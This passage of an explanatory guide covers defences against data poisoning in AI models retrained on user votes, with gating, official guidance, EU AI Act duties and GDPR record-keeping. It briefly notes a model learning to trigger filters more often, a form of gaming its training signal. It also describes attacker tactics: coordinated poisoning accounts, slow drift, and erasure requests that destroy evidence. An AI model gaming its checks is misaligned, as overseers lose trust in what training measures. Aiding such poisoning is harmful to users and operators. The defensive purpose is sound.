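Making a gate stricter can also do harm. If the filter in the example removed 5% of honest votes instead of 2%, it would discard 1,620 instead of 648. Some of the extra discarded votes might be the only reports of a new fault. During an attack, however, waiting a week for approval could do more harm. An operator could let the person on duty tighten a gate at once, if the change expires after a few days unless someone reviews it. Loosening a gate is rarely urgent enough to need the same shortcut.

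A new gate can start in a trial mode that marks votes without removing them. After a month or two, the operator can compare the marked votes with what reviewers found and with any accounts banned since. If the model's own behaviour can trigger the gate, the operator should also watch whether the model starts to trigger it more often, as Cursor's agent did with broken tool calls. The operator should be just as careful when removing a gate, because a filter that hasn't caught anything for a year may be useless or may have deterred attackers.

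### What the official guidance asks for

Several official texts now cover retraining on operational data, but only some of them create legal duties:

| Text | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC principles | Advice | Available now |
| NSA guidance | Advice | May 2025 |
| ETSI standard EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Adopted 8 December 2025; national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it |
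| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Binding for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect before the dates above |

The UK principles have the widest definition of continual learning. For security purposes, NCSC treats a system as learning continually whenever data from its operation affects the model's behaviour, so monthly retraining on votes would qualify. NCSC advises developers to treat each retrained model as a new model, since it may have lost old abilities and may act differently in unusual cases. Developers should check, track and document updates to the model and its data as they did during development, and be able to roll back if they have collected poisoned data.

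The principles also call for version control that shows who changed a dataset and when, and that allows a review before the change takes effect. Every dataset and model should have a named owner. Filters need regular review because attackers may find ways around them. However, NCSC says the principles are not a checklist and don't specifically cover reinforcement learning. Meta used that method to train its chatbot on hearts, and Cursor uses it for Composer. A company that uses reinforcement learning can follow the record-keeping advice but will need more than these principles.

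The NSA guidance, from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls for validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for cleaning the data before every round of training. The guidance is advisory, and the US cybersecurity agency's announcement of it, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages organisations to review it.

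Three of its recommendations need care when the data comes from users:

- It suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided they are few. The results of Souly and colleagues and of Clarke and colleagues are reasons not to rely on this.
- It treats gradual changes in a model's performance as more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. A patient attacker can produce gradual changes, and a targeted attack may not alter the usual measurements at all.
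- It advises against storing suspicious data when checking a dataset before taking it in. That is reasonable for a purchased dataset, which the buyer can usually obtain again. For votes, it would destroy the evidence about the 60 accounts.

The ETSI standard is more precise because it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers, system operators and the people in charge of the data to check and clean data when designing a model, and again when revising the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Developers must keep an audit trail that covers the management of models and datasets over their whole life. Operators must also tell users whether their data is used for retraining.

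The standard's other provisions relevant to a batch record are only recommendations: developers should document the sources of training data, including operational feedback, and test major updates as if they were new models, and operators should be able to restore a known good state. A company could therefore meet every requirement of the standard with a weaker rollback plan than the one in the shopping example. The standard sets no limits on votes, no minimum delay and no acceptable attack success rate, so the operator must choose and justify these thresholds.

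### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act is the binding text that comes closest to covering these gates, but most of its relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most spam filters, keyboards and general chatbots are probably not high-risk, so for them these duties are useful mainly as a guide.

The EU has postponed the duties. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, have until 2 December 2027, and those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product have until 2 August 2028. Articles 12 and 15 are among the postponed rules, but the amendments did not change their wording.

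Article 12, reproduced in EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. The requirement mainly covers what the system does in use. It doesn't require the table of gate counts shown above, though such a table would make the logs much easier to interpret after a retraining cycle.

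Article 15 covers two of the problems that gates address. Providers of systems that continue to learn must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. High-risk systems must also withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, and providers must address attacks such as data poisoning where appropriate. Providers choose which measures to use. Under the summer's amendments, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in that law.

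Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act determines when retraining requires a new legal assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must have it assessed or, in many cases, assess it itself, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that can require a new assessment.

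Gate records are valuable to a provider because they show whether each update stayed within the plan documented in advance. Suppose the documentation for a hiring system describes monthly retraining on recruiters' corrections, with at most 5 corrections per recruiter and a maximum loss of 1 percentage point on any group in the holdout. If the provider raises the cap to 50 corrections per recruiter, it can no longer assume that the exception applies. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be, so it isn't yet clear how narrow a plan regulators will accept.

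The position is less clear for medical devices, which must also satisfy their own EU regulation. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* notes uncertainty about how the two sets of conformity assessment rules fit together when a device keeps learning. The FDA has a similar arrangement in the United States, called a predetermined change control plan, in which a device maker describes planned changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each.

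According to EUR-Lex, a high-risk system launched before the new deadlines is generally exempt from the postponed duties until its design changes significantly. A provider who relies on this exemption will want records showing that years of retraining have not significantly changed the design.

### Keeping records and deleting personal data

A useful record lasts for years, but the votes and chats behind it are often personal data, which the operator may have to delete much sooner. The amended AI Act does not affect the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations. The amended text on EUR-Lex also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep all the data and documents the Office needs to check compliance.

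The GDPR has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so an order from the AI Office would probably take priority for the data it covers. Without such an order, an operator can't keep every chat indefinitely just because it might someday help an investigation.

Official guidance acknowledges the problem but doesn't solve it. The NSA guidance recommends a database that lets people add entries but not remove them, but also acknowledges that operators may need to delete older material. NCSC recommends recording how long to keep each dataset and how to destroy it. It also advises operators to consider how long they might need to explain or defend actions they took based on a model's output, and whether they would need logs, model weights or training data to do so.

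The operator can avoid much of the conflict by storing the record separately from the data. The shopping company's record contains counts, thresholds, scores and decisions, but no user's name or words, so the company could keep it for ten years and delete the votes after two. The list that links votes to accounts is more sensitive, so it needs stricter access controls and its own deletion date.

A plain hash of a vote may still identify someone, because an outsider could hash every likely combination of account and vote and look for a match. The company can prevent this by hashing each account's votes with a separate secret key and destroying that key when it deletes the account's data. The hash of the whole batch remains valid after the deletion because it depends only on the individual hashes. The record would then show that a vote existed and when the company removed it, without revealing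 whose it was.

Once the votes are deleted, however, nobody can reread them, test a new filter on them or retrain exactly the same model. An attacker could exploit this by asking the company to erase all 60 accounts soon after the poisoned model comes out. The totals would survive, and 60 requests from one batch within a few days would themselves be suspicious, but the investigator might no longer be able to show what the accounts had voted for. A company that already suspects an attack should get legal advice about the exceptions before it erases anything.

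Erasing the votes from the dataset also doesn't change version 4.12, which was already trained on them. The company has to retrain or go back to an older version. If it also restores an older dataset, it must reapply every deletion made since that dataset was saved, or it will bring back data that users have asked it to erase.
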